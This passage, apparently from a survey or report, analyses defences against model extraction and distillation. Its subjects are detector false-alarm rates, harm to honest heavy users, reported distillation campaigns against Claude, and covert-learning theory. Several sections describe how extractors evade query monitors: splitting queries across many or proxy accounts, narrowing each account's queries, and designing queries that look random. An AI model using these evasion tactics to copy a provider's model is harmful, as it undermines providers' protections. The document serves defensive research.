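*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) included honest customers whose queries differ from the model's training data in its tests. Its detector, VarDetect, compares a user's last 100 queries as a group with the training data and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold. One simulated honest user sent images from classes the model was trained on. Another sent similar kinds of images from classes outside the training data, such as other road signs.

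The VarDetect results show only whether each user set off an alarm at each threshold, so they don't give a false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect detected all three attacks and flagged neither honest user on all three datasets. At 0.25, it also flagged the honest user with unfamiliar classes on two datasets. At 1.0, it missed the attacker who sent unrelated natural photographs on two datasets.

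The threshold therefore has to fall within a fairly narrow range, and Pal and colleagues went outside it. When they measured how much VarDetect reduced the accuracy of stolen copies, they set the threshold at 0.25, according to the main text (an appendix caption gives 0.5 for the same results), and considered only honest users with familiar classes. At 0.25, some of that protection may disadvantage customers with new kinds of image.

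### Later tests on text

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested two detectors that failed to separate simulated honest users from simulated attackers. PRADA's original procedure, applied to text queries, flagged 51.6% of the honest users and 49.0% of the attackers. SEAT, which looks for pairs of similar queries from one account, flagged 14.3% of the honest users and 15.0% of the attackers.

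Liu and colleagues' own detector converts each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares a window of 1,500 queries with past honest traffic. Like VarDetect, it measures how much the two groups differ using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest windows. However, they drew the honest test queries and the reference queries from the same public datasets, so the test did not cover changes in honest traffic after calibration.

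Real traffic does change. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran an MMD test of this kind on WildChat, a public log of real conversations with a chatbot, treating each anonymised internet address as an account. The threshold was meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. One of Khilar's own tests, with a threshold set once and never updated, also raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no attack. Recalibrating his final detectors on whole past weeks brought the rate down to just under 2% in a later test period.

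These rates count different things, so they can't be ranked directly:

| Detector and test | Honest traffic | Unit wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, Juuti and colleagues | Simulated clients sending images | Chunk of 50 queries | 0.0% to 0.6% |
| PRADA, Liu and colleagues | Simulated users sending text | User | 51.6% |
| SEAT, Liu and colleagues | Simulated users sending text | User | 14.3% |
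| MMD, Liu and colleagues | Text from public datasets | Window of 1,500 queries | 0.3% |
| MMD, Khilar | Real chatbot conversations | Week of traffic from many accounts | 11.6% |

No published test appears to have used a provider's own customer logs. Khilar's test comes closest, but it uses WildChat, which records people chatting rather than businesses sending automated requests. Several people may also share one internet address.

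His results for evaluators are the most worrying for honest heavy users. He simulated teams running a standard set of school maths problems through the model from three or ten accounts. In the final test period, one of his detectors flagged these teams in 87% to 88% of weeks, and it flagged a simulated extraction campaign that also used maths questions in 86%. The detector flags groups of accounts that concentrate on an unusual topic, whatever the users intend to do with the answers.

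### Few extractors among many customers

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than extractors if extractors are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to extractors. A detector that catches 90% of extractors and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts will flag 900 extractors and 999 honest customers.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Number | Share of flagged accounts that belong to extractors |
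|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10% | 99,900 | 0.9% |

If the provider had only 100 extractors, the detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 90 of them and about 1,000 honest customers.

The average false-alarm rate doesn't show which customers the detector flags. Suppose heavy users make up 1% of honest accounts and receive all the false alarms. If the detector flags 0.1% of honest accounts overall, it flags one in ten heavy users. These customers may also account for much of the provider's revenue.

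Published experiments are too small to show that a detector is accurate enough. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, a provider would need to test about 30,000 independent honest accounts with no false alarms. PRADA's test on digits used 15 simulated clients, and even if none had set off an alarm, the true rate per client could have been as high as 18%. Splitting each client's queries into many chunks doesn't solve this, because chunks from the same client resemble each other. Khilar makes the same point about his own data, which had no false alarms in 960 windows but rules out only rates above about 12% because the windows came from just 24 weeks.

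### Why testing every request is hard on heavy users

A detector that tests each request gives a heavy user many more chances to be unlucky. If it wrongly flags a fraction f of honest requests, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n requests is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of requests (f = 0.1%), a customer who sends 10 requests has a 1% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is 63% for 1,000 requests and over 99% for 5,000. To keep the chance at 1% for a customer who sends 100,000 requests, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one request in ten million.

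Errors aren't independent in practice, because a customer's requests usually resemble each other. This lowers the chance that a given heavy user has any false alarm, but the customers who do have false alarms get them repeatedly. A provider that treats a second or third alarm as strong confirmation would be counting the same mistake again.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) recognises that false-alarm rates per query may understate the risk to heavy users. Its defence gives each user a suspicion score based partly on long questions and words such as "define" and "explain". Dai and Dong simulated 500 honest sessions of 50 queries each and tested heavier profiles, including a medical student who asks for many definitions and explanations. The student set off no false alarms. However, 50 queries is very few for a business, which may send that many in a minute.

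Testing requests in larger windows leaves fewer chances for error. A customer with 100,000 requests fills only about 67 windows of 1,500. If each window independently had the 0.3% false positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured, the customer would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. However, larger windows slow the provider's response, because it has to wait for a window to fill.

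A provider can also use a test that stays valid no matter how often the provider checks the result. Khilar uses one that works like a series of bets against the claim that traffic is ordinary. The provider starts with one unit of imaginary money and each week bets that the traffic's score will be unusually high compared with past weeks. If the traffic is ordinary, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. By contrast, checking a separate 1% threshold every week produced at least one false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the attack-free runs.

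The extra safety delays detection. One of Khilar's detectors typically caught a simple extraction campaign in the first week with weekly thresholds but in the third week with the betting test. By the third week, a small model trained on the answers had improved by 12.7 percentage points on a maths test, compared with 8.8 points after one week.

If a provider ran such a test separately on a million accounts, a 1% lifetime error rate would still produce about 10,000 false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce that number but delay detection. The expected time to detect a persistent extractor is roughly proportional to ln(1/α), where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, so lowering α from 1% to 0.01% cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 but only doubles the wait. The limit on false alarms holds only if honest traffic keeps its usual pattern, so it doesn't protect a customer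 who launches a new product and suddenly starts sending different requests.

### What would protect honest customers, and at what price

The provider can compare each customer with others in the same line of work. A labelling firm would then look ordinary, and so would a carmaker's sequences of photographs. Juuti and colleagues already recommend setting PRADA's threshold separately for each use, during a training period that contains only honest queries.

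Finding enough queries known to be honest is difficult, especially for small categories. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when attackers' queries get into the reference data. When these queries made up 1% of the data, false alarms stayed at 1.1% of honest windows, but the detector caught only 31.0% of windows in which one query in twenty came from an attacker, down from 59.7%. At 5%, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of honest windows. In a category of 20 customers with equal traffic, one attacker would supply 5% of the reference data.

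Correcting false alarms carries the same risk. Pal and colleagues suggest that when the security team finds that an alarm was false, the provider could add that user's queries to VarDetect's training data. This would help similar customers, but if the team had mistakenly cleared an extractor, the added queries would train VarDetect to accept extraction.

A provider can give verified customers a larger leakage budget. An evaluator could register its test sets in advance, or a reseller could agree to identify its own customers. Verification establishes who the customer is, but not what happens to the answers afterwards. The larger budget also makes a verified account more valuable to steal or rent, because an extractor could learn more about the model through it.

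The extra checks can burden the users they are meant to help. After Anthropic reported large-scale distillation of its Claude models in 2026, it strengthened verification for accounts it considered high-risk, including educational and research accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. A university laboratory can usually prove its identity, but an independent researcher may have few documents to show.

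A graduated response starts with a further check, which limits the harm from a false alarm. Anthropic uses this approach in filters that block attempts to obtain harmful answers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first filter that uses little compute, screens every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate filter. The first filter can raise more false alarms because it doesn't refuse service to anyone.

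In the example with a million accounts, a first check that wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts would send 9,990 of them to the second. If the second check wrongly confirmed 5% of those, about 500 honest customers would still be flagged, half as many as with the 0.1% detector. This requires the second check to use different evidence. If both checks look for unusual topics, an evaluator who fails one will probably fail the other. The provider also has to keep answering during the second check, so an extractor keeps learning about the model during that time.

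Human reviewers can consider more than the score, and Khilar argues that a provider should act against accounts only after human review. In the original example, one reviewer spending an hour on each of the 1,899 flagged accounts would need about a year. A large provider may have far more accounts to review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026. The January edition of the same page listed 1.45 million for the previous six months.

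According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, users who think a ban is wrong can log in to the banned account and fill out a form, and the safeguards team can then investigate. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans.

Both figures cover every kind of violation, and the company doesn't report how many bans concerned extraction, so neither figure is a false positive rate for extraction. Many wrongly banned users may never appeal, and operators of fraudulent accounts may open new accounts instead of appealing. Users can appeal only after a ban, so a business that depends on the model loses service while it waits.

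Reviewers can't always tell from the queries whether an alarm is false. An evaluator and an extractor may send the same maths problems, as in Khilar's simulations. The reviewer then needs other evidence, such as a contract or a published evaluation, and a new customer may have neither.

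## Does the method survive when one operator uses many accounts?

A provider estimates leakage separately for each account, but one operator can open several accounts, and several users can share the answers they receive. Whoever pools the answers can learn as much as a single user who sent all the queries, while the estimate for each account stays low.

### How much an extractor gains by splitting its queries

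Splitting queries across accounts helps an extractor most when limits tighten faster and faster. In the proof-of-work defence by Dziedzic and colleagues, the puzzle time grows as 1.0075^x, where x is how far an account's total privacy cost is from an ordinary user's expected total. At a distance of 928 units, a puzzle takes about 1,000 times as long as at zero. If the extractor spreads the same queries evenly over ten accounts, each account ends 92.8 units from its expected total, and its last puzzle takes only twice as long as at zero.

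The extractor's whole bill depends on the average puzzle, which the formula also gives if every query adds the same amount to x:

| Accounts | Last puzzle on each account, compared with the easiest | Average puzzle, compared with the easiest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,027 times | 148 times |
| 2 | 32 times | 9 times |
| 5 | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 1.07 times | 1.04 times |

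Adding just a second account removes 94% of the work, so making accounts somewhat harder to open helps a provider little unless it stops extractors from getting a second one. The query counts are also modest. On MNIST, an extractor sending ImageNet pictures would reach 928 units after about 3,400 queries, or 340 on each of ten accounts.

An extractor who uses many accounts still has to solve puzzles on every one, which is why Dziedzic and colleagues argue that their defence covers this case. But under their formula, the puzzles on a fresh account are almost as easy as an ordinary customer's.

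Other policies have the same weakness. With a fixed leakage budget, an operator with ten accounts gets ten budgets. The adaptive noise rule by Yan and colleagues sets a minimum error for each account, however often the extractor repeats a query. Averaging over k accounts with independent noise reduces that minimum by a factor of √k, so 100 accounts reduce it tenfold.

### Estimating what a group knows together

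Kesarwani and colleagues designed their extraction monitor to produce estimates for groups as well as individuals. The surrogate method trains one decision tree on the group's pooled queries and answers. The coverage method combines the members' boxes.

In the main test of groups, ten simulated users each ran the path-finding attack against a BigML tree while the monitor measured coverage. After 1,000 queries per user, the extraction status was 28% for the best-informed user, 51% for the best three together, and 69% for the best five together. An owner who had set a 60% threshold and looked only at individual accounts would have received no warning, even though five of the users had together exceeded it. The status also rose with group size when the users sent random queries and the monitor used surrogates.

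The users' combined knowledge grew more slowly than the number of accounts because their queries overlapped. Four users who each knew a different 28% of the model would together know all of it. The paper describes ten simultaneous attacks and doesn't mention dividing the queries among them, so one operator who coordinated the queries would probably have needed fewer accounts.

### Searching for the most informed group

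The provider doesn't know which accounts belong together, so the monitor has to search for the group of k users with the highest joint status. Checking every possible group is practical only when there are few users. Ten users can form 252 different groups of five, but 24,000 users can form about 66 billion billion.

Kesarwani and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which builds the group one member at a time:

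1. Find the single user with the highest status.
2. Try adding each remaining user in turn, and keep the one who raises the joint status most.
3. Repeat until the group has k members.

With ten users and groups of five, the greedy search trains 40 trees instead of 252. With 24,000 users it trains about 120,000, which is feasible for small decision trees.

Real campaigns involve much larger groups, though. To assemble a group of 24,000 from a million accounts, the monitor would have to train about 24 billion surrogates, the later ones on the pooled queries of thousands of users. At one second each, this would take a single computer about 750 years. Coverage is far easier to combine, because with B4B a provider could count the buckets that at least one member of the group has filled. To test each of a million accounts as the next member, the provider would have to read about 512 megabytes,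 which an ordinary server can do in seconds.

The greedy search can also miss the best group. Suppose a leaf of a decision tree runs from 0 to 1 on two features. User A's queries lie between 0.1 and 0.2 on both features, and user B's lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so each user's box fills 1% of the leaf. If the monitor merges the two boxes into one running from 0.1 to 0.9 on both features, the merged box fills 64%. A third user, C, has covered 10% of another leaf of the same size. A greedy search for the best pair would start with C, add A or B, and report 11%, because it never tests A and B together.

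### Why honest users can look like a group

All ten users in the group tests were attackers, so the tests don't show how often the search would group unrelated honest customers together. It could easily do so, because a joint estimate measures what the members would know if they pooled their answers, whether or not they do.

Customers with different interests look the most suspicious as a group, because their queries cover different parts of the representation space. Dubiński and colleagues plotted the representations of several image tasks and found that they occupied small, separate parts of the space. If three customers with such tasks each filled a different 27% of the buckets, together they would pass the 80% at which B4B's noise becomes severe. A provider with enough varied customers would always find three such customers.

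The number of possible groups makes this worse. A million honest accounts form about 500 billion pairs. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged only one honest pair in a million, it would flag 500,000 pairs.

The provider also has to choose k, the size of the groups it searches for. Nearly every large group it finds will collectively know nearly everything, so the threshold would have to rise with k. One way to set the threshold would be to run the same search on traffic known to come from honest, unconnected customers and record how much the best-informed group of each size knows. The provider would then flag only groups that know more than the recorded amount for their size.

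A joint estimate is much more useful once the provider has separate evidence that particular accounts are linked, such as a shared payment method. The provider can then measure one group instead of searching billions of possible groups, and the estimate can show how serious the problem is. The evidence of a link still has to be good, because a firm that pays for 200 employees' accounts with one card would also have a high joint estimate.

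### Looking for accounts that behave alike

*FDINet* looks for links between accounts in their queries. It tests its defence against a distributed attack, in which one adversary uses several accounts for a common goal. Queries from the same attack should distort the protected network's internal features in similar ways, so a classifier compares these distortions across accounts. The paper covers four image datasets and four types of network, and claims high performance in identifying the colluding accounts.

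This is nearly the opposite of the greedy search, which favours accounts whose queries complement each other. *FDINet* could in principle link accounts that send pictures of different subjects, if they choose or create those pictures the same way. It would have more trouble with an operator who sends ordinary photographs, because many honest customers send those too. Two unconnected clinics that use the same brand of scanner might also produce similar distortions.

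### Giving each account different answers

B4B instead tries to make pooled answers useless. SimSiam, the encoder in its main experiment, returns a list of 2,048 numbers for each query. For each new account, the provider picks a random transformation and applies it to every list that account receives. It might shuffle the numbers, insert constants among them, convert the list into zeros and ones, or apply an affine transformation, which multiplies the list by a matrix and adds a constant to each number.

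An honest customer loses very little accuracy, because a classifier trained on shuffled lists works as well as one trained on the originals, provided the order never changes. On CIFAR-10, customers' classifiers were 90.4% accurate without a transformation and 90.2% accurate with an affine one. Converting the lists to zeros and ones reduced accuracy to 88.8%.

An extractor who pools lists from two accounts must first put them into the same format. They can do this by sending some images through both accounts and using the pairs of answers to learn a translation. Dubiński and colleagues fitted a linear model to such pairs and tested it on another 10,000 images, measuring the angle between each translated list and the one it should have matched. Lists of zeros and ones were the hardest to realign, even after 10,000 shared images, so they gave the strongest protection, but they also hurt honest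 customers the most.

For the full test of extraction, the researchers used affine transformations together with B4B's usual noise. The extractor had 100,000 ImageNet queries to divide among its accounts, and in the two-account test it used the first 10,000 on each account for realignment. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on the stolen encoder:

| Extractor's queries | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
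|---|---|---|
| One account × 100,000, no defence | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| One account × 100,000 | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| One account × 50,000 | 35.7% | 19.7% |
| Two accounts × 50,000 | 39.6% | 23.4% |
| Three accounts × 33,300 | 33.9% | 21.2% |
| Four accounts × 25,000 | 34.0% | 21.2% |
| Five accounts × 20,000 | 32.7% | 29.6% |
| Six accounts × 16,700 | 26.6% | 24.3% |

Splitting queries across accounts helped the extractor only a little. On CIFAR-10, every split produced a better copy than sending all 100,000 queries from one account, but only the two-account split did better than stopping at 50,000. On SVHN, five accounts gave the best result. No copy was nearly as good as one made without the defence.

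Dubiński and colleagues conclude that adding accounts makes extraction impractical, and note that ten accounts would leave no usable data. That result depends on the total limit of 100,000 queries, which would give each of the ten accounts 10,000 queries, all needed for realignment. If each account could send 50,000, the extractor would still have answers for 410,000 different images after realignment. The noise in those answers would depend on how much of the space each account had covered.

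The test may also have missed the attack the paper warns about, in which an extractor gives each account a narrow set of similar images to keep every account's coverage low. The paper's description of the experiment doesn't say that the accounts divided ImageNet by subject. If each account sent a mixture of subjects, each still filled many buckets and received noisy answers, and the noise may have spoiled the copies more than the transformations did. The main results include no test of several accounts without transformations, which would have separated the two effects.

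Dubiński and colleagues point out one obstacle to a narrow split. If the extractor translates everything into one account's format, that account has to receive images from all the other accounts' subjects, which raises its coverage. The extractor can avoid this by translating between accounts in a chain, but errors may build up along the way.

Realignment is hardest for accounts that send few queries. An affine translation between lists of 2,048 numbers has 2,049 unknowns for each number it produces, so in general the extractor needs about that many shared images to determine it exactly. Fewer may be enough for a rough translation, but an account with only a few hundred queries would use most of them for realignment. B4B's noise penalises accounts that cover a lot, and its transformations penalise operators who avoid the noise by spreading their queries very thinly across accounts.

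The method only works for answers that people don't read directly. A provider can shuffle 2,048 numbers without inconveniencing anyone, but shuffling the letters of a diagnosis would make it unreadable. Customers who changed accounts would also have to reprocess any data whose representations they had stored, such as a searchable photo archive.

### Prices and budgets that ignore accounts

Dziedzic and colleagues suggest another response but leave it for future work. The provider would set the puzzle's difficulty from the privacy cost of the current query alone. A query would then require the same amount of computation from any account, so an extractor would gain nothing by splitting queries across accounts.

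A single query is weaker evidence than a running total. Suppose the provider made puzzle time grow exponentially, so that on MNIST the puzzle for an ImageNet picture, at 0.53 units, took 100 times as long as the one for an ordinary digit, at 0.26. A badly written digit on which the teacher models disagreed could reach 0.69 units, and its puzzle would take about 1,500 times as long as an ordinary digit's. If one digit in a thousand were that ambiguous, an honest customer's total work would be 2.5 times what it would be without them. A running total would penalize this customer less, because easy digits offset the hard ones.

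A price that ignores a user's earlier queries also doesn't meter what the user has learned, because it would charge the full amount for a repeated query that reveals nothing new.

At the other extreme, the provider could keep one total for the whole model. Dziedzic and colleagues mention in passing that puzzle difficulty could depend on the leakage from all answered queries. An attacker can't get around a shared total by opening more accounts, but honest customers use it up too. If 1,000 customers share a budget of 10,000 answers, it runs out when each has sent ten queries. An extractor would also make the service slower or less accurate for everyone else, and a rival could exhaust the budget on purpose. A shared budget is more reasonable for accounts the provider already has good reason to think are linked.

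### The scale of coordinated accounts in practice

The experiments used at most ten accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. The report attributed this activity to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

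The number of exchanges per account varied widely around this average. Moonshot had over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts averaged more than 3,400 each. Some of the traffic went through proxy services, which resell access to models that the buyer can't or doesn't want to use directly. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

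Anthropic later made two claims about Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the first concerned 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The news site of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports that the second concerned more than 151 million exchanges from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

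| Reported activity | Accounts | Average exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February 2026 report | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | More than 25,000 | About 1,150 in total, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest time between May and July 2026 | More than 3,500 | About 860 a day |

A person who uses a chatbot at work could easily send 26 messages a day. A meter that looked at one such account would have little data to judge it by. The detector by Liu and colleagues needs 1,500 queries to fill one window, more than the average account sent in either of the first two rows. An account that sent 670 queries to an encoder protected by B4B could fill at most 16% of the buckets, one per query. At that level, B4B adds noise of about 0.00002, far below the 0.5 that ruins a classifier.

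The accounts in the last row are a better target. At 860 exchanges a day, each would send about 6,000 in a week. Limiting each account would at least force the operator to open more accounts. A limit of 100 exchanges per day, for example, would raise the number of accounts needed for 3 million exchanges from 3,500 to 30,000. But Anthropic reports that proxy networks replace banned accounts with new ones, so the protection depends on how hard new accounts are to obtain.

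### How providers link accounts

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It noticed that the accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. This evidence shows which accounts belong together, which the leakage estimates do not, but it doesn't measure how much anyone learned about the model.

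The content of the requests also helped. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own. But tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest a single purpose. The company has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts.

Resellers make it unclear whose learning the provider should measure. If the provider combines all 20,000 accounts in a proxy network, the estimate includes everything the network's unrelated customers asked. If it measures the accounts separately, it may divide one extractor's requests among thousands of estimates.

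Sometimes the extractor doesn't need an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a summary by the consultancy Ankura (2026), some of the companies the report accuses bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from proxy resellers. Even a perfect meter would then attribute the leakage to the people who sent the original questions. Anthropic's response includes banning resellers' accounts that fail verification, which removes the intermediary without having to estimate what its customers have learned.

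A White House memo quoted by Lawfare describes foreign organisations using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies spread their requests over several providers, platforms and routes so that no single organisation would detect them.

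The advisory recommends that AI companies correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that offer many models through one service. It also recommends watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and volumes typical of a large business. These three signs would identify the busiest accounts but could easily miss one that sends 26 messages a day. The agencies also suggest that a provider that suspects extraction subtly alter its answers to make them less useful for training. If the provider links accounts by mistake, an honest customer could get worse answers with no explanation.

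Sharing information would help most when an operator reaches the same model through several cloud platforms. Each platform sees only part of the traffic, and according to the advisory, some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. If the companies could match the accounts, the model's owner could calculate one leakage estimate for all of them.

Metering is harder when an operator spreads requests over different providers' models. A company that takes a third of its training data from each of three providers learns less about each model than if it had taken all the data from one, yet the model it trains might be just as capable. The providers could share evidence that the accounts are linked, but adding up their leakage estimates would make little sense because each estimate is for a different model.

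## Can an extractor's queries be told apart from ordinary ones at all?

An extractor with a single account can also try to look like an ordinary customer. Dziedzic and colleagues tested two attackers who understand the proof-of-work defence and choose queries with a low privacy cost to keep their puzzles easy.

### Attackers who know the price

The EntropyRev attacker has to guess each query's privacy cost. A normal active-learning attack sends the images its half-trained copy is least sure about, in batches of 1,000. EntropyRev instead sends the images with the lowest entropy, which are the ones its copy is most confident about. With in-distribution images this reduced the privacy cost, but it usually made the copy worse too, probably because the copy learns little from images it already labels confidently.

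The WorstCase attacker knows the exact privacy cost of every image in advance. A real attacker who receives confidence values could estimate it only after the provider had answered. Even with this advantage, WorstCase gained little, because in-distribution queries all have similar privacy costs.

These tests are limited because both attackers drew from the same fixed pool of images as the ordinary user and eventually sent all of them. All three therefore finished with the same metered total and the same copy of the model. An attacker with a much larger pool could keep choosing images that add little to the total and never send the ones that add a lot.

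Dziedzic and colleagues also gave both attackers unrelated images. These tests measured privacy cost with the PATE variant that uses similar training images as votes.

| Model and number of queries | Queries | Privacy cost | Seconds with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 | Ordinary | 4.6 | 89 | 98.4% |
| | Unrelated, random | 50 | 42,513 | 98.7% |
| | Unrelated, EntropyRev | 62 | 58,078 | 91.0% |
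| | Unrelated, WorstCase | 34 | 24,474 | 95.3% |
| SVHN, 25,000 | Ordinary | 15 | 257 | 94.7% |
| | Unrelated, random | 168 | 247,506 | 92.5% |
| | Unrelated, EntropyRev | 171 | 224,868 | 86.3% |
| | Unrelated, WorstCase | 26 | 254 | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 30,000 | Ordinary | 16 | 263 | 89.6% |
| | Unrelated, random | 146 | 290,377 | 87.8% |
| | Unrelated, EntropyRev | 149 | 290,672 | 70.9% |
| | Unrelated, WorstCase | 92 | 139,208 | 70.5% |

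EntropyRev, which guesses the privacy cost, had a higher total than random selection on all three models and produced worse copies. Knowing the exact cost did reduce the total, and on SVHN the attacker finished as quickly as an ordinary user and got a copy that was 88.3% accurate. That time is hard to explain, because the Jacobian attack had a slightly lower privacy cost on SVHN (23) but took 5,121 seconds. The order in which the costs accumulated may explain the difference, or the figure may be a mistake.

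These results suggest that an extractor will struggle to pay less than an ordinary customer. They don't show that it needs to.

### When ordinary queries are enough

Dziedzic and colleagues describe two versions of the CopyCat extraction attack, one for attackers who have images from the model's own domain and one for attackers who don't. They tested only the second, because the first sends the same queries as their ordinary user. Those queries produced the accurate copies in the table's "Ordinary" rows, without the unlabeled images that MixMatch needs.

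If extractors and honest customers draw their queries from the same source, no detector can tell them apart by their queries, however much computing power it has. Any detector will flag the same share of both groups on average, so one tuned to flag only 0.1% of honest customers will catch only 0.1% of these extractors.

Detection is more likely to work when ordinary queries aren't enough to copy the model. The extractor then has to design special queries, which a detector might be able to recognize.

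### Few queries, but strange ones

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, by Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, shows how much an extractor can gain by designing its queries. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose score, between 0 and 1, is above a secret cut-off. An extractor can ask about 0.5, then about the middle of whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. This locates the cut-off to within a thousandth in ten queries, while randomly chosen scores would take on the order of 1,000.

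The same advantage exists with more features. A halfspace classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary and returns only the side on which an input falls. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm that learns one in about

2d × log(1/ε)

queries, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error in the boundary's direction. With 50 features and ε = 0.01, this is about 460 queries, using natural logarithms. Learning from random examples takes on the order of (d/ε) × log(1/ε), or about 23,000. The comparison is rough, because the second formula omits constant factors and measures error by the share of wrong labels.

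Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted most halfspaces with 9 cents' worth of queries, or about 900 queries at Amazon's listed price of $0.0001 per online prediction. When the service changed answers at random with a fixed probability, the cost rose to $3.65, or about 36,500 queries.

Decision trees are also vulnerable to designed queries. For trees with yes-or-no inputs, the number of queries an existing algorithm needs is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of nodes and 1/ε, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of each. Unlike the path-finding attack on BigML, this algorithm doesn't need the service to reveal which leaf produced an answer.

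Queries like these can look strange because the extractor in the lending example asks repeatedly about scores just above and below the cut-off, while real applicants' scores are spread out. A provider could alter its answers depending on the input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that this made existing attacks with designed queries less effective, but it didn't stop an extractor who used passive learning, which doesn't depend on choosing queries. They conclude that a provider may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

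For a halfspace, a perfect detector of strange queries would multiply the extractor's work by about 50 in the example but wouldn't prevent the copy. It could protect decision trees much better, because researchers know of no efficient way to learn them from random examples. An extractor restricted to ordinary-looking queries might never copy a tree, unless it can design queries that look random.

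### Learning in public

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) start with a biologist who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity but works in a laboratory where anyone can watch. They ask whether she can design experiments that let her learn the answer without revealing anything to onlookers.

A covert learning algorithm must meet two requirements. With high probability, the learner must end up with a model nearly as good as the best one of the chosen type. The observer, who sees every query and answer, must learn nothing it could not have learned from random examples. Canetti and Karchmer make the second requirement precise with a simulator, a program that receives only random examples and produces a fake record of queries and answers. The algorithm is covert if no efficient observer can distinguish the fake record from the real one. An efficient observer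 is one whose computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

A provider that monitors queries is in the observer's position, except that it already knows the model. That knowledge doesn't help it, because the guarantee holds even if the observer has other information about the function.

The guarantee depends on the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) problem. The secret is a subset of n bit positions. Each example consists of n random bits and a label that shows whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. Without the errors, each example would give an equation about the secret, and solving roughly n equations would reveal it. Even a few errors spoil this method. In the low-noise version, a fraction 1/√n of the labels is wrong. With n = 100, that is 10%, and only about one set of 100 equations in 38,000 is free of errors. With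 n = 10,000, only 1% of labels are wrong, but fewer than one set of 10,000 equations in 10⁴³ is free of errors. There are better methods than searching for an error-free set, but cryptographers assume that none is efficient.

Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learning is possible for three kinds of target:

| What the learner can learn covertly | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Noisy parity functions, the kind of rule hidden in LPN | No efficient algorithm solves low-noise LPN |
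| How strongly a yes-or-no function follows the parity of small groups of its inputs | Even sub-exponential time is too little to solve standard LPN |
| The best approximation to a yes-or-no function by a decision tree of polynomial size | The same |

Sub-exponential time grows faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than an exponential. Assuming that even this much time isn't enough is stronger than assuming that no efficient algorithm exists.

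The learner makes secret random choices when designing its queries. Anyone who knows these choices can see how the queries are related and what the answers reveal. To anyone else, the queries look random, and finding the pattern would require solving a learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. The provider is much like someone trying to read an encrypted message without the key. The similarity is close enough that, with small changes in form, the algorithm for noisy parities also lets two people agree on a cryptographic key in public.

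### Karchmer's theorem

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) applies covert learning to extraction. An observational defence, roughly speaking, tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a user's queries. It is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and stops them from copying the model.

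Karchmer first shows that a provider can prove its model is secure if such a defence is both complete and sound and the model is hard to learn from random examples. Roughly, the defence forces every user to send queries that look ordinary, and ordinary queries aren't enough to make a copy.

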